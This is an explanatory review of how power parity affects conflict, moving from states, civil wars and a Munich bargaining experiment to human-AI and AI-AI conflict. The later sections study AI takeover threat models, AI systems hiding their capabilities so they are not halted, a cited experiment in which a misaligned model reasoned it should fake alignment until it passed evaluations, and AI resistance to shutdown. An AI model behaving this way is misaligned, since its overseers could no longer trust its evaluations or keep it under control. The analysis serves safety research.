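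Crisher (2014), in *Inequality Amid Equality*, compared pairs of states from 1946 to 2001 that were roughly balanced but differed in how strong both sides were. He argued that stronger opponents are more uncertain about what a conflict would cost them, so they should make more bargaining errors and start more conflicts. Once a conflict begins, though, they should be less likely to escalate, because each can inflict enough damage to show the other how much it is willing to bear. The data supported both predictions. For these states, whether a conflict is "harder to settle" therefore depends on whether that means violence is more frequent or more severe.

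### Measuring the odds of winning

Most statistical studies use the capability ratio in place of p, a party's chance of winning. The ratio is one state's share of the pair's combined military spending, soldiers, industry and population. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that it predicts who wins militarised disputes barely better than random guessing. They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same data, and it predicted outcomes far better.

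A poor measure of p can hide a real effect. Suppose that 4 percent of equal pairs and 2 percent of unequal pairs fight in a given period, but a third of the pairs in each group are mislabeled. The recorded rates would be 3.3 and 2.7 percent, so parity would seem to raise the risk by a quarter when it actually doubles it. Nonrandom errors could also create an apparent effect where none exists.

The ratio may fail partly because of which disputes occur. If weak states give in whenever they are sure to lose, most of the remaining disputes will be ones where measured strength is misleading. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the new measure did much better with the same data.

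Carroll and Kenkel used their measure to repeat an earlier study of power and benefits, and reached a different conclusion. The probability of conflict was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits held most of the power. This result fits Powell's model and the study of weak states that hold disputed land, and it counts against any simple claim that dominance brings peace. Carroll and Kenkel also substituted their measure for the capability ratio in 18 other studies that had used the ratio as a control, and it usually fitted the data better.

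Location is another source of error. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) reports that scholars still disagree on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to set off militarised disputes. It faults them for forgetting the loss-of-strength gradient, the economist Kenneth Boulding's term for the way a state's power declines with distance from home. Suppose A is twice as strong as B, and they dispute an island just off B's coast. If A loses half its strength getting there, the two are equals at the island, although an index of national power would still show A ahead by two to one. If the island lay off A's coast and B lost half its strength getting there, A would lead by four to one.

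Relative strength in a value conflict can also depend on where the conflict takes place. A national government may be far stronger than a religious community overall but have little ability to change what the community's members teach their children at home.

### Conflicts that leave no record

If a state gives in before anyone makes a threat, researchers have no dispute to count. This matters especially for Organski's argument, because he expected the weak to give in. The invented figures below show how misleading a count of disputes can be.

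| | Equal pairs | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that want incompatible things | 100 | 100 |
| One side quietly gives way | 20 | 80 |
| Recorded disputes | 80 | 20 |
| Wars | 16 | 8 |
| Wars per recorded dispute | 20% | 40% |
| Wars per pair | 16% | 8% |

In this example inequality halves the risk of war, but a researcher with only the recorded disputes would conclude that it doubles the risk. The unequal disputes look dangerous because the weaker states that did not give in were unusually determined.

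Geller's study starts from disputes, so it could have this problem. But that bias would make parity look safer than it is, and Geller still found more war near parity. The bias could also run the other way. If half of the 80 weak states in the example gave in only after the stronger state had moved its troops, there would be 60 recorded disputes and the same 8 wars, or 13 percent, which would make inequality seem safer. Geller's rivals are also an unusual group, because a state that always gives in to a stronger neighbour is unlikely to have a long history of clashes with it.

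Researchers can avoid this problem by counting every pair of states, including those that never clash. But many distant states have nothing to fight about, and researchers can't tell from the records whether a pair is at peace for that reason or because the weaker state gave up something it cares about. Quiet surrender is a form of settlement, so researchers who miss it will overlook what the weaker party lost and tend to underestimate how readily unequal parties settle.

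For value conflicts, the most serious gap is probably the lack of information about the stakes. Records of disputes show who used force and when, but little about how much each side cared compared with what it stood to lose, which sets the width of the bargaining range.

### Civil wars

Rebels usually begin much weaker than the government they fight, so under Organski's argument most of them should never start a war. Butler and Gates (2009), in *Asymmetry, Parity, and (Civil) War*, consider whether theories about the relative power of states apply to a government and a rebel group. They define relative power as the weaker side's capabilities divided by the stronger side's. If only troop numbers counted, 5,000 rebels facing an army of 100,000 would have a ratio of 0.05. But the army can't use its advantage if it can't find the rebels, so even a very low ratio does not amount to dominance.

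David Cunningham, Kristian Gleditsch and Idean Salehyan (2009) argued that rebels strong enough to threaten the government fight short wars and win concessions. Weak rebels can prolong a war if they operate in remote areas, where the army cannot defeat them but they cannot force concessions from the government. The study's comparison of each rebel group with the government it fought supported much of this argument.

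So in civil wars, a more even balance seems to help the parties reach terms. A war of attrition could explain part of this. Weak rebels in the mountains and a secure government in the capital may both lose little by fighting on, so neither has much reason to quit. Strong rebels make the war more damaging for the government, much as in Zartman's hurting stalemate. But the study covers only groups that took up arms. It omits people who shared the rebels' aims but thought a revolt was hopeless, just as the records of disputes omit weak states that gave in. A more even balance could therefore end civil wars sooner and also make them more likely to start.

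How long peace lasts afterwards is a separate question. R. Harrison Wagner argued that negotiated settlements of civil wars are fragile because both sides keep the ability to fight, whereas a victory destroys the loser's organisation. Roy Licklider (1995) tested this on 91 civil wars since 1945 and found support for it only in wars over identity, such as ethnic or religious ones. In those wars, peace was less likely to break down after a victory than after a settlement, but genocide was more likely.

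Wars over identity are the civil wars closest to value conflicts, so Licklider's result is relevant, but it favours dominance only on whether the fighting resumes. The loser has not accepted the outcome and may simply be unable to resist. The comparison between settlements and victories is also imperfect, because governments negotiate mainly with rebels they have failed to defeat. A settlement may therefore collapse mainly because the rebels are still strong, rather than because the two sides signed an agreement. Trying to impose a victory on the same rebels might have led to more years of war.

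### The Munich experiment

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by assigning strength at random and observing every pair, including those that settle without fighting. Herbst and colleagues did this in Munich with 288 students, who each played 30 rounds with changing opponents. In every round, two players had to divide a prize of 549 points, worth about 11 euros. If they failed to agree, they fought for it in a Tullock contest.

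The experimenters varied the players' relative strength by changing how many points each had to spend per unit of effort. In some groups the stronger player spent 4 points per unit and the weaker player 5, which gives the stronger player a 56 percent chance of winning if both behave as the theory predicts. In other groups the amounts were 2 and 7, which raises that chance to 78 percent. Both players knew both amounts, and the computer assigned the roles anew each round.

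The rules of bargaining also varied. Half of the groups received a proposed split that gave each player what they could expect from a fight plus half of what the two would save by not fighting. If either player rejected it, they usually fought, but when only one objected, the computer imposed the split anyway a tenth of the time so that it was always worth answering honestly. In the other groups, the players wrote down their own demands at the same time and fought if the demands added up to more than the prize.

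| | Effort costs 4 and 5 | Effort costs 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's predicted chance of winning | 56% | 78% |
| Proposed split, in points | 305 and 244 | 427 and 122 |
| Points each player can expect to lose by fighting instead of taking the split | 136 | 95 |
| Conflict with a proposed split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Conflict with free demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |

The imbalance made no significant difference to the rate of conflict when a split was proposed, as Wittman had argued in 1979, but it doubled the rate when the parties chose their own demands. The preponderance school's prediction failed in both cases.

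Fights between near-equals used up more of the prize, as Tullock's model predicts, though players in all groups spent more than the predicted amount. Among players who set their own demands, a fight used up about 56 percent of the prize near parity and 41 percent under the large imbalance. Multiplying these figures by the rates of conflict gives an average loss of 15 percent of the prize near parity and 22 percent under the imbalance. Near-equals who set their own demands therefore wasted less overall, because they fought less often. When a split was proposed, the average loss was 18 to 19 percent both near parity and under the imbalance.

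### Why the imbalance mattered

The option of an equal split seems to have helped the near-equals settle. They demanded half of the prize 67 percent of the time, and 46 percent of pairs divided it equally. When the imbalance was large, players demanded half only 13 percent of the time, and fewer than 1 percent of pairs divided the prize equally. Schelling's argument about obvious solutions would suggest this pattern.

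But the lack of an obvious solution does not account for most of the difference. Herbst and colleagues ran another version in which the players saw a reasonable suggested division but could still demand whatever they liked, and many demanded more than it gave them. Conflict fell from 53.2 to 51.2 percent under the large imbalance and rose from 26.9 to 32.0 percent near parity, but neither change was statistically significant.

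Herbst and colleagues think that people had different views of what was appropriate, and that a large imbalance widened the gap between those views. A player who thinks strength should count and one who thinks everyone should get the same are only 30 points apart when the two are almost equal, but about 150 points apart under the large imbalance. Demands did vary more in the unequal groups.

Mutual optimism probably played little part. Players could use a calculator to try out different levels of effort, and the numbers they entered for their opponents roughly indicate the odds they expected. Under the large imbalance, the stronger players expected to win about 60 percent of the time and the weaker ones about 42 percent. These averages add up to 102 percent, so the two sides nearly agreed, though both greatly underrated the advantage. Near parity, each side put its own chance at 52 to 54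 percent, so combined optimism was slightly higher. Not everyone used the calculator, and particular pairs may have disagreed even where the averages nearly matched.

When unequal players reached an agreement, it was surprisingly generous to the weaker one. The stronger player received 312 points on average and the weaker one 178. In fights, the stronger player averaged 318 points and the weaker one only 3, so peace mainly benefited the weaker player. This is the opposite of the robber and the wallet, and may be one reason agreement was difficult, since the stronger player had little to gain from it. Unequal players who agreed also left 11 percent of the prize unclaimed, compared with 2 percent for players near parity.

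### Who rejected the proposals

In theory, no player should have rejected a proposed split. Weaker players rejected about 30 percent of proposals near parity and 33 percent under the large imbalance, while stronger players rejected about 9 percent in both conditions. Weaker players learned to accept more often, and under the large imbalance their rejection rate fell to about 20 percent in later rounds.

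When the experimenters proposed equal shares to near-equal players, conflict still occurred in 36.8 percent of cases. The weaker players now rejected the proposal only 8 percent of the time, but the stronger ones rejected it 35 percent of the time. Some players seemed to mind receiving 274 points when the other player received 275.

This helps explain why near-equals did better without a proposal. Any fixed division displeases someone, and one objection is usually enough to start a fight. If players can set their own demands, two who both favour an equal split will agree, and so will two who both think the stronger should get a little more. They fight only when a stronger player who insists on an advantage meets a weaker one who insists on equality. If 35 percent of the stronger players and 30 percent of the weaker ones are that stubborn, this should happen about 10 percent of the time. The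 actual rate of 27 percent shows that players had other reasons for demanding too much.

The experimenters also offered terms that did not match the players' strength. When near-equals were offered a lopsided split of 427 and 122, the weaker players rejected it 62 percent of the time, although they could expect slightly less from fighting. When very unequal players were offered a split of 305 and 244, the stronger players, for whom fighting was more profitable, rejected it 45 percent of the time. These results support Powell's emphasis on the gap between strength and shares more directly than any data on wars, because the experimenters could change the shares while holding the players' strength constant.

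An earlier experiment by Changxia Ke, Konrad and Morath had a similar result. Herbst and colleagues report that conflict between equally strong players rose from 24 to 55 percent when the offer was a 70–30 split instead of an equal one. Those players had just won a contest as allies, which may have made unequal terms more offensive to them.

A mediator would therefore help most when the parties are unequal, provided the mediator knows how unequal they are and both sides accept the estimate. In a value conflict, the parties may also reject the idea that strength should decide the terms. The weaker players in Munich who turned down a profitable offer seem to have had a similar objection, or to have preferred a small chance of coming out ahead.

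The experiment does not test Organski's claim about outright dominance, since the stronger player's predicted chance of winning never exceeded 78 percent. In Tullock's contest, the weaker party can also fight while spending little and always expects to gain something by it, so handing over everything is never better than fighting. The students competed for small amounts of money that they could divide in any way they liked, and no deal changed anyone's strength. But like parties to a value conflict, they disagreed about fairness, and that alone led them to fight over a third of the proposals.

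### Other bargaining experiments

The balance of power may matter less when players make offers in turn. Herbst and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Katri Sieberg and others that found no clear relationship between unequal power and early agreement. One player proposed a division of $10, and the other could accept it or make a counteroffer for the remaining $9. If the first player refused the counteroffer, they fought at a cost of $2 each, and the first player's chance of winning was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent. About a quarter of the pairs fought, whether the odds were close or lopsided. These players could see what their opponent wanted before deciding whether to fight, while those in Munich had to guess.

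Players also tend to use less of their advantage than the theory predicts. Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich varied the fixed payment each player would receive if they failed to agree. According to a summary by Herbst and colleagues, players stayed close to equal shares and adjusted their demands too little when their position changed. When they made their demands simultaneously, they failed to agree 32 percent of the time, a rate similar to that of the near-equals in Munich. People may divide things equally out of habit, even when an equal split no longer suits both sides.

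This habit can also prevent fights. Many value conflicts resemble the experiment in *When Parity Promotes Peace*, where players could fight over an indivisible prize or agree to toss a fair coin for it. The coin prevented only some of the conflicts between near-equals, and it also reduced conflict between very unequal players. Some strong players evidently preferred a fair or quick procedure to their better odds in a fight.

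Edward Lawler, Rebecca Ford and Mary Blegen (1988) gave bargainers the ability to damage each other's payoffs. Equals used this power less often when both had more of it, and unequal bargainers used it more often than equals did. Mutual vulnerability seems to have restrained the equals, as Wolfers would have expected. But it has a disadvantage for parties who hope to trade across their differences, because they need to trust each other enough to reveal what they care about most. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (1998) found that the power to punish undermined trust between negotiators and made it harder for them to find agreements that served both sides.

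## Humans and AI systems of comparable strength

The players in Munich knew what a unit of effort cost each of them, so they could work out the odds. People in conflict with an AI system would have much less information for doing this, and the system's strength might change during negotiations. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflicts between people and AI systems that have opposing goals, can anticipate an opponent's moves and have roughly human-level power.

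Goldstein sets aside much weaker AI systems because they pose little threat, whatever their goals. Much stronger ones would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. He concludes that war is fairly likely at parity, but he isn't claiming that parity is worse for humanity than AI dominance. If an AI system could take whatever it wanted, people could lose everything without a war.

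### Which of Goldstein's causes depend on parity

Goldstein expects three things to cause war: capability that is hard to measure, rapid shifts in power, and a lack of obvious limits that both sides would respect.

Capability is hard to measure mostly because AI systems are new and unlike people. No AI system has fought a war against humanity, so neither side has past wars to learn from. Researchers understand little about how these systems reach decisions, and a system that behaves predictably in tests may surprise them elsewhere. AI systems may also decide far faster than people, and nobody knows how much that would help in a fight.

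These problems exist at any balance of power, but parity makes the resulting mistakes more dangerous. If people credit an AI system with half its real strength, they overrate their own chance of winning by 17 percentage points when the two sides are equal, by 2 points when humans are 20 times as strong, and by 4 points when the AI is 20 times as strong. Goldstein also describes a cruder error, in which leaders see AI systems as docile tools and put their own chance at 100 percent. That error keeps growing after parity, from 5 points when humans are 20 times as strong to 50 at parity and 95 when the AI is 20 times as strong.

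Goldstein also expects the two sides to disagree about the odds, partly because AI systems and people may analyse the same evidence differently. If so, Fey and Ramsay's proof that the two sides cannot both be optimistic gives little reassurance, because it depends on them starting with the same beliefs.

How quickly power shifts from humans to AI systems depends on how quickly the systems improve. Goldstein notes that they improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but sometimes gain an ability suddenly, and could improve much faster once they help to build their successors. Rapid improvement would give people a motive for preventive war, and as in the earlier examples, the danger could come well before the two sides were equally strong.

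Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right to self-improvement. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited amount makes the AI stronger. But Fearon's work on concessions suggests that small steps can be safe. People could give the AI more computing power a little at a time, and this would fail mainly if a small addition produced a large jump in ability.

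Finally, the two sides may be unable to limit a war once it starts. Human enemies have sometimes spared cities or avoided poison gas because each could see what the other was sparing and retaliate in kind. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres may be in human cities. In Goldstein's numerical example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

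This problem comes from the differences between the parties, so equal strength would not solve it. Those differences could also remove one of the advantages of parity. Near-equals in Munich often agreed on half each, but it is unclear what half would mean between people who need farmland and machines that need chips and electricity. Goldstein suggests creating similarities, for instance by giving AI systems their own territory or publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

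### Strength without property

Under current law, an AI system could become as strong as humanity while owning nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems are the property of the companies that make them, and that these companies may switch them off or reprogram them at will. In Powell's terms, the AI's chance of winning a conflict rises while its holdings stay at zero.

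The table applies Powell's formula to an AI system that holds none of what is in dispute and to one that already holds a quarter of it.

| AI's chance of winning | Chance of war if the AI holds nothing | Chance of war if the AI holds a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 16% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 19% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 19% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 25% |

If the AI holds nothing, the gap between its power and its holdings is one half at parity, the widest it can be between equals. The gap keeps widening after that, but the risk of war has already peaked. Three quarters of the increase in risk comes before the AI has a 25 percent chance of winning.

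The last column shows that concessions can also come too early. When the AI has only a 5 percent chance of winning but holds a quarter of the prize, people are the dissatisfied party and may fight to take it back. The safest course in this model is for the AI's holdings to grow with its strength. That is difficult if the AI wants computing power, because each concession then makes it stronger and gives a reason for another.

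The exact percentages depend on Powell's assumption about how much damage fighting does. They also rest on the assumption that everything is in dispute. An AI system that shared many human goals would have less to gain from an equally damaging war, so it would be easier to satisfy.

### Rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some property through trade. They start from a game in which people and AI systems each choose whether to attack the other. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. This is an extreme case of the first-strike problem. To deter a surprise attack, peace would have to give each side at least 5,000, or 10,000 in all, but it produces only 6,000.

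Salib and Goldstein first consider a right not to be deleted. In their example, people then make the AI work mostly for them, which is worth 3,500 to them and 1,500 to the AI. The AI obeys because a rebellion would bring it only 1,000. This arrangement would fail if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The two sides would then have only 3,999 to share, but the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. The right also helps the AI only by making people worse off, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it.

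Salib and Goldstein therefore favour giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then supply a cure for a disease in return for computing power. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, since the loser could not go to court afterwards, but a long series of small trades would give each side more to lose from a war.

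With Salib and Goldstein's numbers, peace can last once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side, but war can still break out because neither side wants to be the only peaceful one. If trade is worth 3,000 to each, cooperating is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to cooperate. If trade is worth 11,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still easily refuse, because this would be a more convincing sign of good intentions.

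An AI could use its earnings to become dominant, so Salib and Goldstein would forbid it to buy weapons or improve itself without human oversight. They also suggest that people keep some way to make a war damaging for AI systems, such as an off switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing those chips would probably hurt AI systems much more than people.

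They argue that rights would at worst delay a war that would otherwise start immediately. This depends on their assumption that the original game makes war almost inevitable, and they acknowledge that other games are possible. Delay could also hurt people, who might win an early war but have no chance in a later one. If people foresee this, they have a motive to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein think that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before peace stopped being worthwhile for it. Even if it were better than people at every task, it might gain by having them maintain its data centres while it did something more valuable. An important exception they name is that people might need energy or another scarce resource that the AI could put to better use.

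### A peaceful settlement can leave people worse off

An AI system that prefers trade to war may still offer poor terms. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) compares the peaceful bargain with life before AI, whereas earlier work compared it with war.

Suppose people have 100 units of wealth before a powerful AI arrives. If they fail to reach an agreement with it, they will be left with 40, their disagreement point, because it will either fight them or outbid them for land and energy. They accept an offer of 55 because it is better than 40. The agreement avoids a fight but leaves people much poorer than if the AI had never existed.

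Mohseni identifies two things that give people leverage over an AI that does not care about them. One is its dependence on what they supply, such as labour and chips. The other is the cost they can impose on it if bargaining fails. In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its output that the AI could produce from the same resources without people. Let n be the share people need to be as well off as before AI, and m the share that keeps human workers and institutions functioning. Exchange alone can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

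1 − θ > max(m, n)

The left side is what the AI would lose without people's cooperation, which is the most it will give up to keep that cooperation. If AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands, people need only a fifth of them to live as well as before, so n is 0.2. If m is 0.1, exchange can work as long as the AI would lose more than 20 percent of its output without people. The condition does not include the AI's capability, because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation but also produces more alone, though capability does matter if it makes people dispensable.

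Let γ be the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. People can be as well off as before if 1 − θ + γ is greater than both m and n.

| Output the AI would lose without people | Damage people could do | Can people be as well off as before? | What keeps the AI to such terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Yes | Exchange is enough |
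| 0.1 | 0.3 | Yes | Exchange and threat |
| 0 | 0.3 | Yes | Threat alone |
| 0 | 0.03 | No | Nothing |

The last two rows could describe the same threat at different times. If people can destroy 30 units of output, they threaten 30 percent of an AI's maximum output when that maximum is 100, but only 3 percent when it is 1,000. This gives people a reason to prefer parity to AI dominance, even if parity brings a greater risk of war, because an AI of roughly equal strength has to take the damage seriously.

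If the condition is met, people can get a good deal, but they aren't guaranteed one. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it gives people only enough to keep them working or to get them to accept. In the example, if m is 0.1 and people would lose half of what they had before AI in a breakdown, they end up with about 62 percent of their former wellbeing. This can happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

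Some people also have more leverage than others. Mohseni shows that if the AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls the supply of chips may prosper while everyone else loses.

Once people have no leverage, only an AI that cares about them will leave them as well off as before. Mohseni measures how much it cares by the weight it places on their wellbeing compared with its own goal. A very capable AI gives up a great deal by leaving resources to people, so it has to care about them almost exclusively. The numbers depend on the units chosen, but with n at 0.2, the weight must be at least 0.24 when the AI can turn one unit of resources into one unit of its goal, and at least 0.97 when it can turn one unit of resources into 100.

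Competition makes such care harder to maintain. If caring systems leave 20 percent of their resources to people, systems that leave nothing will grow faster unless they face an expected penalty of at least 20 percent. A monitor that catches half of the uncaring systems and confiscates half the resources of those it catches imposes an expected penalty of 25 percent, which is enough. If it catches only 30 percent of them, the expected penalty falls to 15 percent and the uncaring systems spread.

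Mohseni assumes, without proving, that AI systems will need people less as they become more capable, and that the damage people can do will shrink relative to what the systems produce. The paper also assumes that the AI's bargaining power will grow and that a breakdown will become more harmful to people. New kinds of work might keep people useful, however. The conclusion that nearly complete care is necessary also depends on the assumption that the AI's appetite for resources grows much faster than people's ability to live well on less. The definition of the disagreement point and the two kinds of leverage don't depend on any of these forecasts.

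### Halting, and the incentive to look weak

People might respond to these prospects by stopping AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's model, they stop whenever they expect a worse bargain later than the one they have now, even if continuing could have benefited both sides.

Suppose halting AI development leaves people with 60 and the AI with 20. If development continues, there will be 300 to divide, but the AI will be strong enough to leave people with only 40. People therefore halt, although both sides would have preferred a division that gave people 100 and the AI 200. This is the commitment problem behind preventive war, with a halt in place of an attack. An enforceable promise from the AI would solve it, but the AI may later be able to outwit whoever enforces the promise. Mohseni concludes that people should arrange such commitments while they still have leverage, because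 the terms will depend on bargaining power at the time.

An AI that partly cares about people can make an unnecessary halt more likely. In one of Mohseni's examples, moderate care improves the present bargain more than the future one, so people have more to protect by halting. The problem disappears only when the AI cares about people almost fully.

To halt an AI at the right moment, people have to know how capable it is. But if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, a highly capable system gains by appearing weak, whereas a strong party usually wants its opponent to recognise its strength. Mohseni shows that the system will hide its ability if it loses less than (1 − η)V by doing so, where V is the value of being allowed to continue and η is the chance that testers detect the concealment. If continuing is worth 10 and testers catch 30 percent of attempts, the system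 hides its ability as long as it loses less than 7 by doing so.

Both caring and uncaring systems have reason to conceal their capability, since both may want to continue. Tests then show neither how capable a system is nor what it wants, and evidence of concealment doesn't show that its goals are bad. The result assumes that highly capable systems are not too common, since otherwise people would halt development without waiting for evidence. Mohseni recommends basing decisions to halt on more than capability.

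### Whether a dominant AI would bother to harm people

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) is more optimistic about AI dominance. Barnett argues that an AI of roughly human ability would avoid theft and violence if it had legal ways to pursue its goals, because breaking the law could get it shut down. As AI systems came to dominate the economy, harming people would become easier but less useful. Barnett compares people in that future with hunter-gatherers today, who rarely interfere with anyone else's plans.

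People harm wild animals that pose no threat, usually by clearing the land where the animals live. Barnett replies that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and make agreements, and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AI systems might also protect weaker agents because they expect newer systems to surpass them.

In the comments on the post, Steven Byrnes objects that bargaining theory offers little protection here. If war takes fewer resources and becomes safer for the AI systems every year, the settlement people will accept rather than fight gets worse every year. Eventually, they could be offered only a painless death in return for not resisting. Barnett answers that such extortion would probably still leave people better off than if AI had never existed, because AI systems would create so much wealth, and that people could have something like a comfortable retirement.

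Mohseni agrees with Barnett that if an AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably want people's land and energy, and could take them by outbidding people in the market. More wealth makes it easier to afford to support people, but gives an indifferent AI no reason to do so. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AI systems' goals have a limit. People who also value being able to correct an AI need it to care about them even if its goals are limited, because accepting correction could mean giving up those goals.

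### Deals while people are stronger

If people would get poor terms from AI systems once those systems were dominant, they have a reason to negotiate earlier. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating AI systems that secretly have hostile goals for revealing those goals and helping to prevent a takeover by later, more dangerous systems. An early system with little chance of taking over might have no better option than to accept. *Making deals with early schemers* predicts that a stronger system would demand a substantial share of control over the future, and a larger share if it doubted that people would keep their side of the deal.

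People must offer an AI more to prevent a takeover attempt when the attempt is more likely to succeed or the AI trusts them less. Suppose an AI values every unit of resources equally and gets nothing if a takeover fails or people break their promise. If it has a 2 percent chance of taking over and fully trusts people, any offer above 2 percent of all resources is enough. If it thinks they are only 50 percent likely to keep their promise, they have to offer more than 4 percent. At parity, where the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over, the required offer is 50 percent of all resources with full trust and 100 percent with 50 percent trust.

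Human dominance therefore makes this kind of deal easier to reach. Risk aversion in the AI would also help. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that people could satisfy a risk-averse system with much less than half of all resources, even if it had a 50% chance of taking over. A quarter would be enough if the system valued resources by their square root, as in the earlier example, and trusted people to keep the deal.

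The main obstacle is that people may not be able to make a believable promise. Developers control much of what an AI system sees and remembers, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) notes that developers routinely lie to it in tests. A system offered a generous deal may reasonably suspect another test. The proposed remedy is for companies to declare in advance when they will be honest with their systems, but a system would also have to believe that declaration. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, which would not depend on long-term promises.

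*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a different bargain, in which people let an indifferent AI become superintelligent in return for a share of the universe. It argues that the AI would break its word once it was strong enough. This objection is weaker against Redwood Research's proposal, where the AI does its part first and people do theirs later. But people would still have to work out what to offer. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about whether AI systems want anything, and that it is unclear which entity people would be negotiating with.

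### How long parity might last

Parity could be brief if AI systems keep growing stronger relative to people. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength, and the ratio of the AI's strength to people's doubles every year. The AI's chance of winning would then rise from 40 to 60 percent in 14 months. If the ratio doubled every three months, the same rise would take three and a half months. If a modest advantage usually decides a fight, so that the odds of winning equal the cube of the strength ratio, the rise would take less than five months even with yearly doubling.

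The whole transition takes much longer than the short period of near-equality. With yearly doubling and the first rule for the odds, the AI needs eight and a half years to go from a 5 percent to a 95 percent chance of winning. Most of the danger from preventive war and from a mismatch between power and holdings could therefore fall outside the period of near-equality, and a government that prepared only for parity might prepare too late.

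These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the relative strength of people and AI systems in a conflict. Progress in AI research could also strengthen both sides, and the balance may hardly change if people have reliable AI systems that improve as fast as the hostile ones. Goldstein's proposal to cap improvements in capability would also slow the transition, but a cap that took effect when the two sides were equally strong would preserve any mismatch between the AI's strength and its holdings.

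AI systems would reach parity with humans in some places sooner than in others. Goldstein is especially concerned about civil wars in countries with weak governments, where AI systems could match the state's strength long before they could match humanity's. They could become that strong gradually, for example by striking against their employers, then pooling money and eventually forming their own police forces.

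Humans and AI systems might both fail to recognise that they had become equally strong. Mohseni cites research in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which Anthropic built a misaligned version of its model Claude, which reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it passed its evaluations. These results show that systems can hide their abilities or goals, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

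An AI system could be just as unsure. If it suspects that it is being tested, it cannot tell whether an apparent chance to escape or an offer of payment is real, which may make it cautious. If people and the AI underrate the AI by the same amount, they still agree about the odds and can settle. War is more likely if the AI discovers its real strength while people still rely on tests it has learned to fail.

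Better tests would help only up to a point, because an AI that expects people to halt it still has a reason to hide its ability. Rewarding disclosure could weaken that reason. In the earlier example, continuing is worth 10 to the AI, and testers catch 30 percent of attempts to hide. If hiding also lowers the AI's payoff by 1, then hiding has an expected value of 6. The AI should therefore reveal its ability if people offer a reward it values at more than 6 and it believes they will deliver it.

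## Conflicts among AI systems of similar capability

Two AI systems with incompatible goals may be able to settle their conflict in ways that people cannot. A program can copy itself, let an opponent read its code, or build a successor that has to keep a promise. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge.

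### Which causes of conflict remain

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's explanations of war to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Clifton argues that rational agents fight only for a handful of reasons, and that greater intelligence does not automatically remove those reasons. The essay does not discuss equal capability, so the answers in the table come mostly from the models in earlier sections.

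| Cause of conflict | Does parity make it worse? |
|---|---|
| Private information about strength or resolve | Yes if the cost of fighting is fixed; hardly at all if close fights cost more, as in Tullock's contest |
| No way to make a believable promise | Yes for surprise attacks at a fixed cost; no for promises to a weak party, which a dominant party can break freely |
| An indivisible prize and no lottery for it | Equals can agree on a fair coin more easily, but without an enforcer the loser has more reason to fight |
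| Incompatible commitments | Yes, if the systems also work at similar speeds |
| Spite, or refusal to forgive | No, though a dominant party may end the fight sooner |

Training could produce spite by accident. If developers keep the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can do well by hurting opponents even when this lowers its own score. Suppose each of two systems values its own payoff minus half of its opponent's. If a fight would lower each payoff by 0.1, the range of settlements both prefer to fighting shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.07, whatever the balance of power. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely, but milder forms still leave less room for a settlement when something else goes wrong.

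### Reading each other's code

Private information leads to conflict only if the parties cannot or will not reveal it. A strong system that can prove its strength has a reason to do so, because it will get better terms. Silence then suggests weakness, so moderately strong systems prove their strength too, and eventually only the weakest have nothing to gain by revealing theirs. Clifton notes that this can fail when the proof would also reveal something an opponent could exploit. For example, a system might be unable to show how good its defences are without showing how to get past them.

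Because they are software, the two systems could get around this by copying themselves, letting the copies inspect each other, and having the copies report only what the bargain requires. Alternatively, one system could reveal everything if the other first commits not to exploit it. Clifton cites a result from work with Anthony DiGiovanni that agents able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an efficient equilibrium available.

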